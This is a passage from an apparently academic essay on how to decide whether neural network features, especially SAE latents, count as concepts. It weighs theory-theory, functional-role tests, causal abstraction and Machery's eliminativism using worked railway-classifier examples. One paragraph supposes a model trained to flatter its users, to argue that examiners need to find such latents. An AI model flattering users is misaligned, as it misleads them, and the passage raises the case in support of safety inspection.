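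Links between features don't show that a model has domain knowledge either. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how SAE latents in earlier layers affect latents in later ones. In one example sentence, a latent that seems to mark plural nouns was active on "dogs" and influenced a later latent involved in choosing a plural verb. This causal link concerns a rule of grammar, which the model could follow without any causal knowledge about dogs.

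### What researchers have tested in models

Nobody seems to have run all three parts of this test on a model's internal features. It is hard to find even direct adaptations of Keil's, Ahn's and Rehder's experiments for language models. The closest work examines how models relate labelled properties to one another, or how they extend and adjust what they know about a category.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether networks capture known relations between labels. For instance, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so the directions for these two labels should be close together. They measured stability between two training runs as the share of each label's nearest neighbours that were the same in both. If two of the three nearest neighbours of "grey wings" match, the overlap is two-thirds.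 Stability was low for CAVs on photographs of birds and on simple drawn shapes. It was also low for concept embedding models, a variant of the concept bottleneck in which each label has a list of numbers instead of one value.

They also used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of a digit's direction should be its colour. This was true of every CAV, but concept embedding models got 13% of the labels wrong, which is surprising in such a simple task. Even a perfect score would show only that the network had learned which features occur together. The colour of the ink doesn't cause the shape of a 2, and a network could learn every such pairing without any causal theory.

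Another approach includes relations in the explanation. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) describes CoReX, a method that finds the parts of a picture that contribute most to an image classifier's answer, then learns logical rules about how those parts are arranged. Both a teapot and a vase may have a handle and something like a spout, so a list of parts may not distinguish them. With CoReX, the explanation can instead be that the picture shows a teapot because "the spout is right of the handle". Finzel and colleagues report that the rules agreed well with the classifiers' answers and that experts found explanations combining pictures and rules useful for judging a classifier.

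Explanations like this would suit feature B better than a list of objects, because a photograph can contain a person and railway tracks without the person being near the tracks. But the teapot rule is not a causal explanation. As Finzel and colleagues note, it holds only for teapots that face right. A person's theory of teapots would include the fact that the spout lets the tea out, which explains why teapots have spouts whichever way they face.

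*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) tests language models' inferences about categories more directly. It gives models a premise about an invented property, such as "all bears have the T9 hormone", and asks whether a particular bear has it. Other premises refer to "some bears" or just "bears". The experiments cover 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories, with 12,000 text-only questions and 60,000 with pictures. Inventing the property is a good precaution because it prevents a model from answering from memory, and it would also suit the third part of the domain-knowledge test. But the premises don't state what causes the property, so a model can answer correctly by understanding "all" and "some".

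*LECAT* (2026) tests whether models can adjust their expectations of a category to fit the context, which a causal theory should help them do. Models of every size had difficulty with this, especially when the context weakened or contradicted the usual link between a category and an attribute. Word-for-word repetition of such links in the training data made models less flexible, possibly because they memorised the sentences. Someone who knows *why* birds nest in trees, and hasn't just memorised that they do, can work out what changes for a bird that can't fly. The models' difficulty is therefore some reason to doubt that they rely on causal theories of everyday categories, but the evidence is indirect because a model could have a causal theory and fail to apply it.

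Researchers could run the first two parts of the test on existing SAE latents. They could take a latent labelled "influenza" and write pairs of short case notes. One patient in each pair would have fever, aches and a cough but no virus, and the other would carry the virus without symptoms. A latent that represents the disease should be more active for the patient with the virus, and one that represents a typical case of flu should be more active for the patient with symptoms. The notes would have to describe the virus without naming it, because the latent might respond to the word "influenza" even when a note says the patient doesn't have it.

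### Stripes without a common cause

Feature A, which fires on black-and-white stripes, fails this test, although it did well on perceptual coherence, typicality and exemplars. Zebras grow stripes, road crews paint them on pedestrian crossings so that drivers will notice, and referees wear them to stand out from the players. No single theory explains why these things belong together. A would fire on a horse painted with stripes but not on a zebra dyed brown, so it tracks appearance even where a person reasoning about causes would not. Removing A also rarely affects the output, so the network probably does not rely on it for inferences about anything else.

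Crossings and referees' shirts both have stripes because strong contrast is easy to see, so a shared cause connects these two things that A fires on. But a feature for things that people have made easy to see should also fire on a yellow safety vest, and A doesn't.

Feature C fires on photographs of wet pavement, a wedding party and a keyboard in close-up. It has a better chance of qualifying as a concept under theory-theory than under the other standards, because things that look nothing alike can have the same cause. For example, the photographs might share something about how the camera recorded them that nobody has noticed. Until someone proposes such a cause, we can't tell which changes to a photograph would preserve it and which would remove it, so we can't run the first two parts of the test. Removing C reliably changes the network's answer, but that doesn't show that the network uses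 C to represent a cause. C therefore doesn't qualify as a concept by this standard, though a good hypothesis about its inputs could give us reason to reconsider.

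## Functional role and what the network does with a feature

Removing feature C reliably changes the network's answer, but none of the standards so far gives a good reason to call C a concept. Removing feature A changes almost nothing, although A did well on several of those standards. Anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers may suspect that these standards favour the wrong feature. The alternative is to judge a feature by its functional role, meaning what causes it inside the network and how it affects later processing and output.

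### Concepts as roles

The philosopher Ned Block defended a general version of this idea, conceptual-role semantics, in the 1980s. On this view, what leads to a concept and what follows from it determine which concept it is. Someone has the concept *and* if they are ready to infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and to infer either half from the whole. The mental pictures that accompany these inferences don't matter. Block thought that the role inside the head was one part of meaning and that links to the outside world supplied the rest.

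A feature's functional role can include much more than the causal knowledge that theory-theory requires. For example, a latent that represents plural nouns such as "dogs" and influences the choice of verb has a clear functional role without involving any theory of dogs.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns the idea into a definition for neural networks. Concepts have an abstractional role, which is to sort things: the concept of a metro applies to the systems in Munich and London and not to a bus. They also have a functional role, which is to make certain tasks possible. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums that she hasn't seen before. A part of a network then represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

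- it is active when the network receives instances of the concept
- removing or changing it takes away or alters what the concept does in the network's predictions

Most methods for labelling features check only the first condition. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence that individual units represent human concepts and found it very weak, because the units often respond only loosely to the supposed concept and don't play its role.

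Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is reluctant to say that networks have concepts and proposes instead that they have functional concept proxies. Part of a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles in those tasks as a concept would in a person, but fails to do so in some task outside the set. For example, a person's concept of a dog leads them to say "look, a dog" and to expect that the animal may obey "sit". A feature in an image classifier might support the first but not the second. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for *person*, but only because its designers built it in, whereas deep networks can develop proxies themselves.

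Under Boge's definition, the verdict on a feature depends on the tasks, so an analyst has to list the tasks before testing. This is an advantage because it leads to claims someone can check, such as "this feature plays the role of *near the tracks* when the network classifies daytime photographs."

### What a feature is for

A feature's effects don't determine what it is *supposed* to do. Without some notion of purpose, we can't say that a feature has made a mistake, only that it was active. Many philosophers define this purpose by history. If a pattern of brain activity helped frogs' ancestors survive by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function in frogs today. Applied to AI, this approach defines a feature's function as whatever training selected it for.

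The conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for looking at present use instead. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and a component gets its function from what it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows how the component works. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but forming them was still a function of the minerals because the plates made the concrete durable. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot answers factual questions, one of its features can have a function that no engineer has noticed, even if the company trained the model to predict the next word.

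Defining a latent's function by what it contributes to the model's deployed task suits interpretability, since people who inspect a model usually want to know how it will perform that task. The definition works less well for safety checks. Suppose training has rewarded a model for flattering its users, and a company then deploys it to give accurate answers. A latent that produces the flattery contributes nothing to accuracy, so it has no deployment function, but an examiner badly needs to know what it does. The training history would at least explain why the latent is there.

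### From a small nudge to removal

The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues, which came up earlier as a way to rank features, is an early and rather weak test of functional role. Let f(x) be the activation for photograph x, let h be the part of the network that turns activations into a "zebra" score, and let v be the direction for stripes. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

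where ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each number in the activation rises.

The TCAV score, the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero, counts only the sign of each effect, so it can be high even when the effects are tiny. Suppose the network gives every zebra photograph a score of 9 for "zebra" and 2 for "horse", the runner-up, and that stripes contribute 0.05 of the 9. The TCAV score is 1, but without stripes the "zebra" score would still be 8.95. S(x) can also be zero when stripes have a large effect. If the "zebra" score is 10 × min(s, 1), where s measures how strongly the network detects stripes, then at s = 3 a tiny change in s has no effect and S(x) is 0, but removing the stripes would take the score from 10 to 0.

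Intervening on the feature, for instance by setting its value to zero, avoids both errors. But removing a feature may not reveal its role if another feature can have the same effect. Suppose a classifier outputs "ship" whenever it detects a harbour or a bay. In a photograph with both, removing either feature leaves the output unchanged, so each looks irrelevant.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) deal with this by looking for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the network's answer, and the smallest sets that preserve the answer when all other concepts are erased. In the example, {harbour, bay} is a set of the first kind, and {harbour} and {bay} are each a set of the second. With n concepts there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, and checking one set properly would mean trying every combination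 of the remaining concepts. They therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer, which reduces the check to a single run of the network. They found that "harbour" alone preserved the answer "ship" for some photographs, and "forest" alone preserved "deer" for some others. Harbours and forests are surroundings, so the test exposes the kind of reliance on scenery that Müller and Klausing's participants overlooked.

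### Swapping values between inputs

Removing a feature shows that it matters, but not what it contributes. To find that out, researchers can write down a small causal model of how they think the network works, then test it by copying internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach, called causal abstraction.

Suppose a second railway network should answer "dangerous" only if a person is near the tracks and the line is in use. An analyst thinks a certain feature encodes whether a person is near the tracks, but it might instead encode the network's final answer. To test this, the analyst takes the feature's value from one photograph, inserts it while the network is classifying another, and compares the resulting answer with what each explanation predicts.

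| Photograph being classified | Photograph supplying the feature's value | Answer if the feature carries "near" | Answer if it carries the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker far from a busy line | Visitor standing on a closed line | Dangerous | Safe |
| Visitor standing on a closed line | Commuter at the edge of a busy platform | Safe | Dangerous |
| Commuter at the edge of a busy platform | Walker far from a busy line | Safe | Safe |

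The top row is the most informative. Both photographs are safe, so if combining them produces "dangerous", the feature is very unlikely to carry the verdict. The bottom row can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same answer. The usual score is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the proposed model's prediction. A feature that carries "near" would score 3 out of 3, and one that carries the verdict would score 1 out of 3. An analyst who chose only swaps like the one in the bottom row would get a perfect score whichever explanation was right.

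Korznikov and colleagues tested SAE latents by swapping values between words. They replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and had the language model continue the text. A good edit changes the output so that Paris is in Japan, but leaves other facts the same, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

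Their fully trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74 at most settings, which looks like good evidence that the latents have separate roles. The partly random SAEs that they used as a comparison came in three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when it fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** what each latent responds to stays random, apart from a threshold, and training adjusts its direction.
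- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version did as well as the trained one, reaching 0.78 at its best. This is weaker evidence against the trained version than it seems, because a soft-frozen latent can still learn a good deal. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost at right angles to any direction u that the network uses, so the direction 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with u. The two fully frozen versions are stricter controls, and they did worse but still scored roughly 0.6.

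A likely reason for these high scores is that the test trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 latents to swap, instead of swapping one at a time. With 32 latents for every dimension, a mask can find a combination that encodes a city's country even if no single latent does. The result undermines any claim that a high score identifies "the latent for countries", but not the use of swapping to test a feature that an analyst has named in advance.

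### Necessity, sufficiency and independence

Most of these tests examine a network after training. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, train for the right functional roles directly. They attach a layer of named concepts to an existing network, as in a concept bottleneck, but each concept has a list of numbers whose length indicates whether it is present. A final part, h, computes the output from these lists. Write M for all the lists together, h(0) for the output when every concept is switched off, and Δⱼ for the change in output when concept j alone is switched on. Training pushes the network towards three conditions:

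- **Necessity:** for every concept j that is absent, replacing its list with one from a case where it is present leaves h(M) unchanged.
- **Sufficiency:** h(0) + Σ Δⱼ over the concepts that are present equals the correct output.
- **Independence:** h(M) − h(0) = Σⱼ Δⱼ, so the separate contributions add up to the total.

In one task, a simulated aircraft follows another and the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Suppose the correct control command is 4 and the output with every concept off is 0. If "climb" alone gives 3 and "lead pursuit" alone gives 1, these two concepts are sufficient, because their separate effects add up to 4. If the output with both on is also 4, they are independent. If it is 6, the extra 2 comes from their interaction, so they are not independent.

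"Necessity" here means that *absent* concepts have no influence. Usually, a concept is necessary for an answer if the answer would change without it, as in the tests by Canizales and colleagues. The condition here guards against an explanation that cites "climb" when "dive" is affecting the controls, but it's an odd thing to require of every network. If nobody is near the tracks and we insert the value for "near", the answer *should* change to "dangerous".

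Requiring independence would also rule out some good networks. In the second railway network, being near a closed line is safe, and so is being far from a busy one. Nearness and busyness each contribute nothing alone but together produce "dangerous", so their contributions aren't additive. A network with a sensible causal picture of danger would therefore fail the condition, and training it to pass might make that picture worse.

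The measurements are more persuasive than the conditions. For the aircraft, Rountree and colleagues estimated how much of the effect on the output passed through the concepts that were present. In their network, the share was 94.5%. An earlier design by other researchers named the concepts correctly more than 90% of the time, but only 50.0% of the effect passed through the concepts that were present, the share we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, since the same network reached 88.1% without the extra training conditions.

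They also tested a standard concept bottleneck model on bird photographs by switching off each of 112 attributes in turn. Switching off attributes that a bird didn't have should have changed nothing, but it accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, even though the model identified attributes with 97.7% accuracy. A unit can therefore match its label almost perfectly while the network uses the unit's small leftover values for something else.

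### Latents that copy and latents that recall

If a feature has a stable role, we might expect removing it to have the same effect every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They distinguish value-like latents, which carry fixed information such as a link to France, from pointer-like latents, which perform an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt contains. In programming, a pointer is a variable that stores where to find a value.

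To find pointer-like latents, the researchers used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In one, the prompt is a string of random words in which a five-word sequence appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. The other three were labelling sets of words, applying made-up rules ("every storpist is a stopin") and translating single words, which also draws on what the model learned in training. The researchers kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model got right, across nearly all versions of the task. This left between 4 and 78 latents per task. For value-like latents, they used the test with cities and countries and kept the thousands of latents that a trained mask selected. None of the latents from the four prompt-based tasks was among them.

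The pointer-like latents matter to the model's answers. Removing all those selected for a task lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In one case, removing nine latents reduced accuracy on the word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing any active latent disturbs the network a little, but removing nine others that were about as active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

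Hoang and colleagues then removed latents one at a time. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation and F is the rest of the network, the effect of latent j on the scores for the next word is

F(x̂ without latent j) − F(x̂).

The experiment compares SAE reconstructions with and without the latent, so the SAE's own reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent. It covers up to 64 contexts per latent and measures the average cosine similarity between the effects in pairs of contexts. A value near 1 means that removing the latent pushes the output in nearly the same direction across contexts.

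| Latents | Number analysed | Always the same direction | A few shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like | 10,632 | 25 | about 19% |

The value-like row leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts. Most of the remaining latents in both groups had scattered effects or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because Hoang and colleagues selected them in different ways, and the study covers only one layer of one model. But it gives little support to the common assumption that a labelled latent has one predictable effect on the output.

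A latent can have a single role even when its effects on the output vary widely. For example, suppose a latent copies words and the output has only two scores, one for "apple" and one for "car". The latent changes these scores by (1, 0) when the word to be copied is "apple" and by (0, 1) when it is "car". The cosine similarity between these effects is 0, but the latent does the same job both times. A functional-role test therefore has to describe the job at the right level. In this example, the right description is "raises the score of the word to be copied", because "raises the score of 'apple'" is wrong when the word is "car".

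### Features that track one concept and move several

A feature's response can also be much more selective than its effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar that controlled four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They had correct labels for every sentence and could correlate two properties, for example by making sentences about science usually positive. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small language models and measured what the latents responded to.

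Most latents that responded to one property responded to no other. But each property was spread over many latents, and a simple classifier kept improving substantially until it used at least ten of them. It is therefore risky to dismiss a feature because removing it has little effect, since other latents may carry the same information.

Mueller and colleagues then chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on each label, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to see which labels changed. They define the selectivity of a latent as

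selectivity = |change in its own label| / Σ |change in each unrelated label|,

with every change measured in the logarithm of the label's probability. Mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.62, depending on the model and the SAE, and most values were around 0.3. The best individual latents scored much higher, up to 2.74. A second measure, independence, compares a latent's effect on its own label with the effects that the latents for unrelated labels have on it. Its means were between 0.21 and 0.42.

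These scores look worse than they are because the denominator adds up the changes in all the unrelated labels. If steering a latent changes its own label by 2 and each of eight unrelated labels by 1, its selectivity is 2/8 = 0.25, although its own label changed twice as much as any other. Setting a latent to five times its normal maximum may also cause side effects that wouldn't appear in ordinary use. Still, an examiner who reduced a "negative sentiment" latent might also change the tense or the subject, and couldn't have predicted this from the latent's examples.

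The side effects were at least predictable. Suppose raising a "positive" latent changes the positive label by 2, and raising a "past tense" latent changes it by 0.5. If the latents don't interact, raising both should change it by 2.5. Mueller and colleagues found that such sums accounted for 93–100% of the variation in the combined effects. The latents therefore seem to act on separate parts of the activation space, even though each influences several labels through later layers.

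Other researchers have found a similar gap between what a feature responds to and what it affects. According to Hoang and colleagues, Arad and colleagues distinguished in 2025 between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, and output features, which affect the model's writing in ways people can understand. Freiesleben's definition requires a feature both to respond to the concept and to perform the concept's function in the network.

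### Holism

If a concept's role includes everything that leads to it and everything that follows from it, a single new connection makes it a different concept. If we train one of two copies of the railway network to report whether a train is sounding its horn, feature B gains a consequence in that copy, so strictly speaking the two copies no longer share that concept. Holism, the view that meaning depends on the whole web of connections, has this difficulty, and so does theory-theory if every belief belongs to the theory.

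A holist can reply that the two networks have *similar* concepts, if not identical ones. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no respectable measure of similarity, because two words may be close together in one space and far apart in another, and nothing determines which space to use. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) answers by pointing to how researchers compare language models in practice. They treat two models as capturing a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. For example, if "platform", "train" and "ticket" are the three words closest to "station" in each model, then by this measure both capture its meaning in the same way, even if one has 300 dimensions and the other 4,000.

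This works for words because both models use the same words, so we know which neighbours to compare. Latents from two SAEs have no shared names. But two image classifiers can receive the same photographs and give the same answers, so an analyst can match their features by comparing which photographs activate each one and which answers change when it is removed.

The other reply is to count only some of the connections. Boge's definition already does this, since it considers only the roles a feature plays in a stated set of tasks. B has the same role in both copies of the network if the task is to flag danger, but not if the task includes predicting horns. Whether two features count as the same concept then depends on a purpose, much as Goodman said of similarity. This is not a serious problem for an examiner who has a definite purpose.

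### The giraffe that the network doesn't use

A feature can have a sensible label and a real effect without being a unit of the network's processing. Suppose a network represents a giraffe by three directions at right angles, one each for a long neck, a patchy coat and the savannah. One later part of the network uses the neck direction to estimate height, another uses the coat direction to classify texture, and a third uses the savannah direction to predict the climate, but no part uses the three together.

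An SAE may still learn a "giraffe" latent, because the training penalty is lower for one combined latent than for separate neck, coat and savannah latents. A "bird" latent may fail to fire on robins for the same reason. The giraffe latent responds to giraffes and nothing else, and removing it changes the output because the neck, coat and savannah are deleted together. It therefore seems to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions.

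Grindrod illustrates this mistake by imagining that we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be identical, and we can combine them to rebuild many words. But the strips result from the font and the way we cut the paper, and are not parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, latents that can rebuild an activation aren't necessarily the parts that the network works with.

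Finer interventions can distinguish the two cases. We can remove the neck, the coat and the savannah one at a time and add up the effects. If the sum equals the effect of removing the giraffe latent, the latent has no effect beyond those of its parts. If a later part of the network responds only when all three are present, for instance by producing the word "giraffe", the effects won't add up, and the network does use the combination. The analyst has to find the three smaller directions first, though, and an SAE that has learned a giraffe latent may not contain them.

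### Effects that mean nothing to anyone

The opposite worry is that functional role counts too many directions as concepts. Almost any change to an activation affects the output to some degree, so if having an effect were enough, almost every direction would be a concept. Grindrod points out that we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature exactly halfway between a latent for salt and a latent for air conditioning systems. But pushing an activation in that halfway direction would still change the network's output.

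A defender can reply that having a role requires more than having an effect. The feature has to occur in the network's normal operation, matter more than equally active features, and have effects that follow some rule, as the copying latent's do. There is no reason to think the halfway direction meets any of these requirements. The requirements, together with the matched controls that Hoang and colleagues used, exclude most arbitrary directions.

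Some features will meet all the functional requirements and still mean nothing to a person. Someone who thinks that concepts must be communicable won't call these features concepts, and Freiesleben's term "human concept" requires that at least one person use the concept and be able to communicate about it. The label matters less than what an examiner does next, because a feature that meets the requirements is part of how the network reaches its answers whether or not anyone can name it. Whether such a feature could count as a concept of the machine's own is a separate question.

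### Features A, B and C by what they do

Feature A fires on black-and-white stripes but fails the functional test, because removing it rarely affects the output. It would still fail with a high TCAV score, since the score can be 1 even when the effect is negligible. If the network spreads its representation of stripes over ten features, however, removing A alone would do little, and the analyst should remove all ten together. If that changed the output, the group would have the functional role that A alone lacks.

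Feature B meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing *a person close to railway tracks*. It fires when someone is close to the tracks, and its firing causes the network to answer "dangerous". The variety of scenes that activate B counted against its perceptual coherence but is irrelevant here. A further test would take B's value from a photograph of someone close to a snowy branch line and insert it when the network processes a photograph of a summer field. The answer should change from "safe" to "dangerous", and the snow should make no difference. B remains a proxy in Boge's sense if it can't support other conclusions that people draw, such as that the driver will probably sound the horn. Its deployment function is to signal closeness, because that is how it helps the network flag danger.

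Feature C, which fires on wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard, fares better under functional role than under any standard so far. C can't represent a human concept on Freiesleben's definition, because it responds to no known category. But removing it reliably changes the network's answer, and the next step is to check whether the new answers are better or worse. If removing C makes the network miss real dangers, C has a function that nobody has identified. If the answers improve, C is a fault, which the examiner can detect even without a name for what C responds to.

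## Whether one theory can cover every concept

The tests in the previous sections give conflicting results for the same features. Feature B, which fires when a person is close to railway tracks, does badly on perceptual coherence and well on functional role. Perhaps only one of the theories behind these tests is right. Or each may be right about some concepts, and then no single test can be the standard for every feature. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation, although philosophers disagree about what follows from it.

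### Machery's case against the word "concept"

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues in five steps that psychologists should probably stop using the word "concept".

1. In psychology, someone's concept of dogs is the knowledge about dogs that comes to mind by default, whatever the context, when they classify a dog, reason about dogs or understand the word.
2. For most categories, people have at least three such bodies of knowledge: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory.
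3. These are separate concepts of dogs, not parts of one concept.
4. They have little in common that psychologists could discover, because they contain different information and people often use them in different mental processes. "Concept" therefore doesn't name a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties for a common reason. Water is a natural kind because all samples of it consist of H₂O.
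5. Scientists should drop a term that names no natural kind unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs. Keeping "concept" encourages a futile search for one theory that fits everything, so psychologists should talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

For the first step, Machery cites a 1982 experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. People took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk stinking up the neighbourhood as after reading about one sitting under a willow. But they took longer to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the preceding sentence gave them no reason to think of walking. So stinking seems to be part of people's default knowledge about skunks, while they retrieve the fact about roofs only when they need it.

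The second step rests on decades of experiments in which different theories fit different results. In one, landscapers and other tree experts often judged conclusions about trees by thinking about possible causes, whereas similarity-based theories predict that people rely on typicality. Machery also cites a 1991 experiment by Allen and Brooks in which people had both a rule and remembered examples for the same category, and the two could give conflicting answers. A theory with only one kind of concept has trouble explaining this result.

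The third step is the most controversial. Machery says that two pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts if using one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they produce conflicting judgments and the person treats both as equally authoritative. Most people associate grandmothers with grey hair, but they give up this association when they meet a young-looking woman whose daughter has a child. The belief that grandmothers have grey hair and the belief that a grandmother is a parent's mother can therefore be parts of one concept. By contrast, many people seem to accept conflicting judgments about tomatoes. Machery and Seppälä asked people about pairs of sentences such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% accepted both. But the words "in a sense" invite people to look for a sense in which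 each sentence is true, and Machery admits there is no clear evidence that they would accept both without those words.

The fourth step also has a gap. Machery acknowledges that when people combine concepts, as in "pet fish", a single process seems to use prototypes, exemplars and theories together. Virtel adds in *A Response to Machery's Response* that even in classification, there is too little evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct processes.

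### Why several kinds need not mean elimination

The philosopher David Danks replied to Machery that prototypes, exemplars and theories are special cases of one mathematical framework, graphical models. A graphical model is a network of points and links, with numbers that specify how strongly the linked things depend on each other. Danks proved that for each of the three theories, some class of graphical models produces the same judgments. This weakens the claim that no single theory can account for the data. But it doesn't help an analyst much, because a framework that can represent all three kinds of knowledge doesn't by itself predict which kind a person or a neural network will use.

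A stronger reply accepts that concepts vary but rejects the proposal to eliminate the term from psychology. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2020) argues that concepts are a functional kind, a class whose members do the same job. Pendulum clocks and digital watches, for example, have very different mechanisms but both tell the time. The job of concepts is to support reasoning, planning and language, and they let creatures think flexibly about things that aren't in front of them. Weiskopf also points out that the visual system may store prototypes of its own. Psychologists need the word "concept" to explain how these differ from a prototype that someone can use in any thought.

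*Are concepts a natural kind?* (Löhr, 2023) challenges Machery's premises. Many psychologists now think that the knowledge people use changes with the situation, so a definition of "concept" shouldn't require that knowledge to come to mind in every context. Löhr also argues that we should explain classification by how memory connects pieces of information and makes them available, not by the type of information. For example, we recognise a dog called Rex quickly because the information that barking animals are usually dogs is available at the right moment. We would recognise Rex just as well if we also falsely believed that barking animals are cats, as long as that belief never came to mind when we met one.

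Löhr uses this idea to explain people's conflicting judgments about tomatoes. After a little thought, people can reconcile these judgments by deciding that a tomato is a fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. They would never connect what they know about gold with what they know about water in this way. So the prototype, the exemplars and the theory of tomatoes may all belong to one concept, and concepts may be a natural kind after all. However, thinking about tomatoes might create the connection instead of revealing one that was already there. Still, the argument is enough to show that having several kinds of knowledge about a thing doesn't by itself justify eliminating the notion of a concept.

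Both sides accept that people store different kinds of knowledge about the same thing, and this matters for interpretability whatever we call those kinds of knowledge. Suppose an SAE has two latents that an analyst has labelled "tomato". One is active in recipes and makes the model more likely to write "vegetable", while the other is active in botany textbooks and makes "fruit" more likely. We could apply Machery's conditions by increasing one latent's activation to see whether the other becomes active in later layers, and by increasing both to see whether one reliably overrides the other. If neither happens, it would be misleading to report that the model has a single concept of a tomato.

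### Causes select the properties, similarity sets the range

Bloch-Mullins thinks the search for a general theory failed because psychologists treated causal knowledge and similarity as alternatives. She proposes that people use both whenever they classify something. Causal knowledge, along with a person's goals and the other things under consideration, determines which properties matter. Similarity then determines how much something can differ on each of those properties and still belong to the category.

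Her example of Jack, who rolls his eyes three times an hour, and Jill, who does so once, shows both steps. A theory about teenage hormones makes eye rolling relevant and eye colour irrelevant. Similarity then supplies the cut-off that the theory lacks. If the teenagers someone knows roll their eyes two to five times an hour, and the adults at most once, Jack falls within the teenage range and Jill doesn't.

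The range against which people judge similarity can change. In a 1986 experiment, people judged two small black discs to be more alike when the third disc they saw was larger. Similarly, after a week with a comedian who rolls his eyes twenty times an hour, the difference between how often Jack and Jill roll theirs may seem too small to matter. People also compare causal links. A man who rolls his eyes as often as Jack, but because of a muscle disorder, is less similar to a teenager than he would be if only the rate of eye-rolling counted.

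Rehder's experiments can't show how people set a range, but a 1995 study by Waldmann and colleagues comes closer. They taught people about categories such as a disease, with body weight described in four steps from "slightly underweight" to "anorexic". Participants' errors decreased gradually as cases fitted the causal story more closely. This fits the integrated account, although Bloch-Mullins presents such experiments as illustrations rather than proof.

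Her account improves on older hybrid theories, in which people use typical features for quick judgments and a definition for slow ones. Those theories don't explain why some features count and others don't, or how close a match has to be. But she leaves open whether people set the range with prototypes, exemplars or both, so her account doesn't settle the dispute between prototype and exemplar theories.

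The account suggests a two-part test for features. Suppose an analyst thinks a feature represents a person in danger from a passing train. Distance from the rails matters to this danger, and snow and clothing generally don't. The analyst first changes one property at a time and checks that the feature responds only to those that matter. The analyst then moves the person away from the rails in small steps and checks where the response falls off. The table gives invented results for two features, for a railway line where the danger ends about three metres from the rails.

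| Distance from the rails | In danger? | Response of a narrow feature | Response of a broad feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| 2 metres | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| 4 metres | No | 1 | 9 |
| 8 metres | No | 0 | 8 |
| 50 metres | No | 0 | 0 |

If both features ignore snow and clothing, both pass the first part, but only the narrow one passes the second. A better label for the broad one would be "a person somewhere on railway property". The analyst could then substitute a faster train. The danger would extend further from the rails, so the range of a feature that represents danger should also grow.

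### Things to take from a burning house

Some categories group things only because they serve the same goal. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people make up to achieve something, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to take from a burning house. The second might include children, pets and family heirlooms. These don't look alike or share a cause, and people wouldn't ordinarily group them together. Barsalou found that such categories are much less well established in memory than ordinary ones like "fruit", so they don't fit Machery's definition of a concept, but people clearly reason with them.

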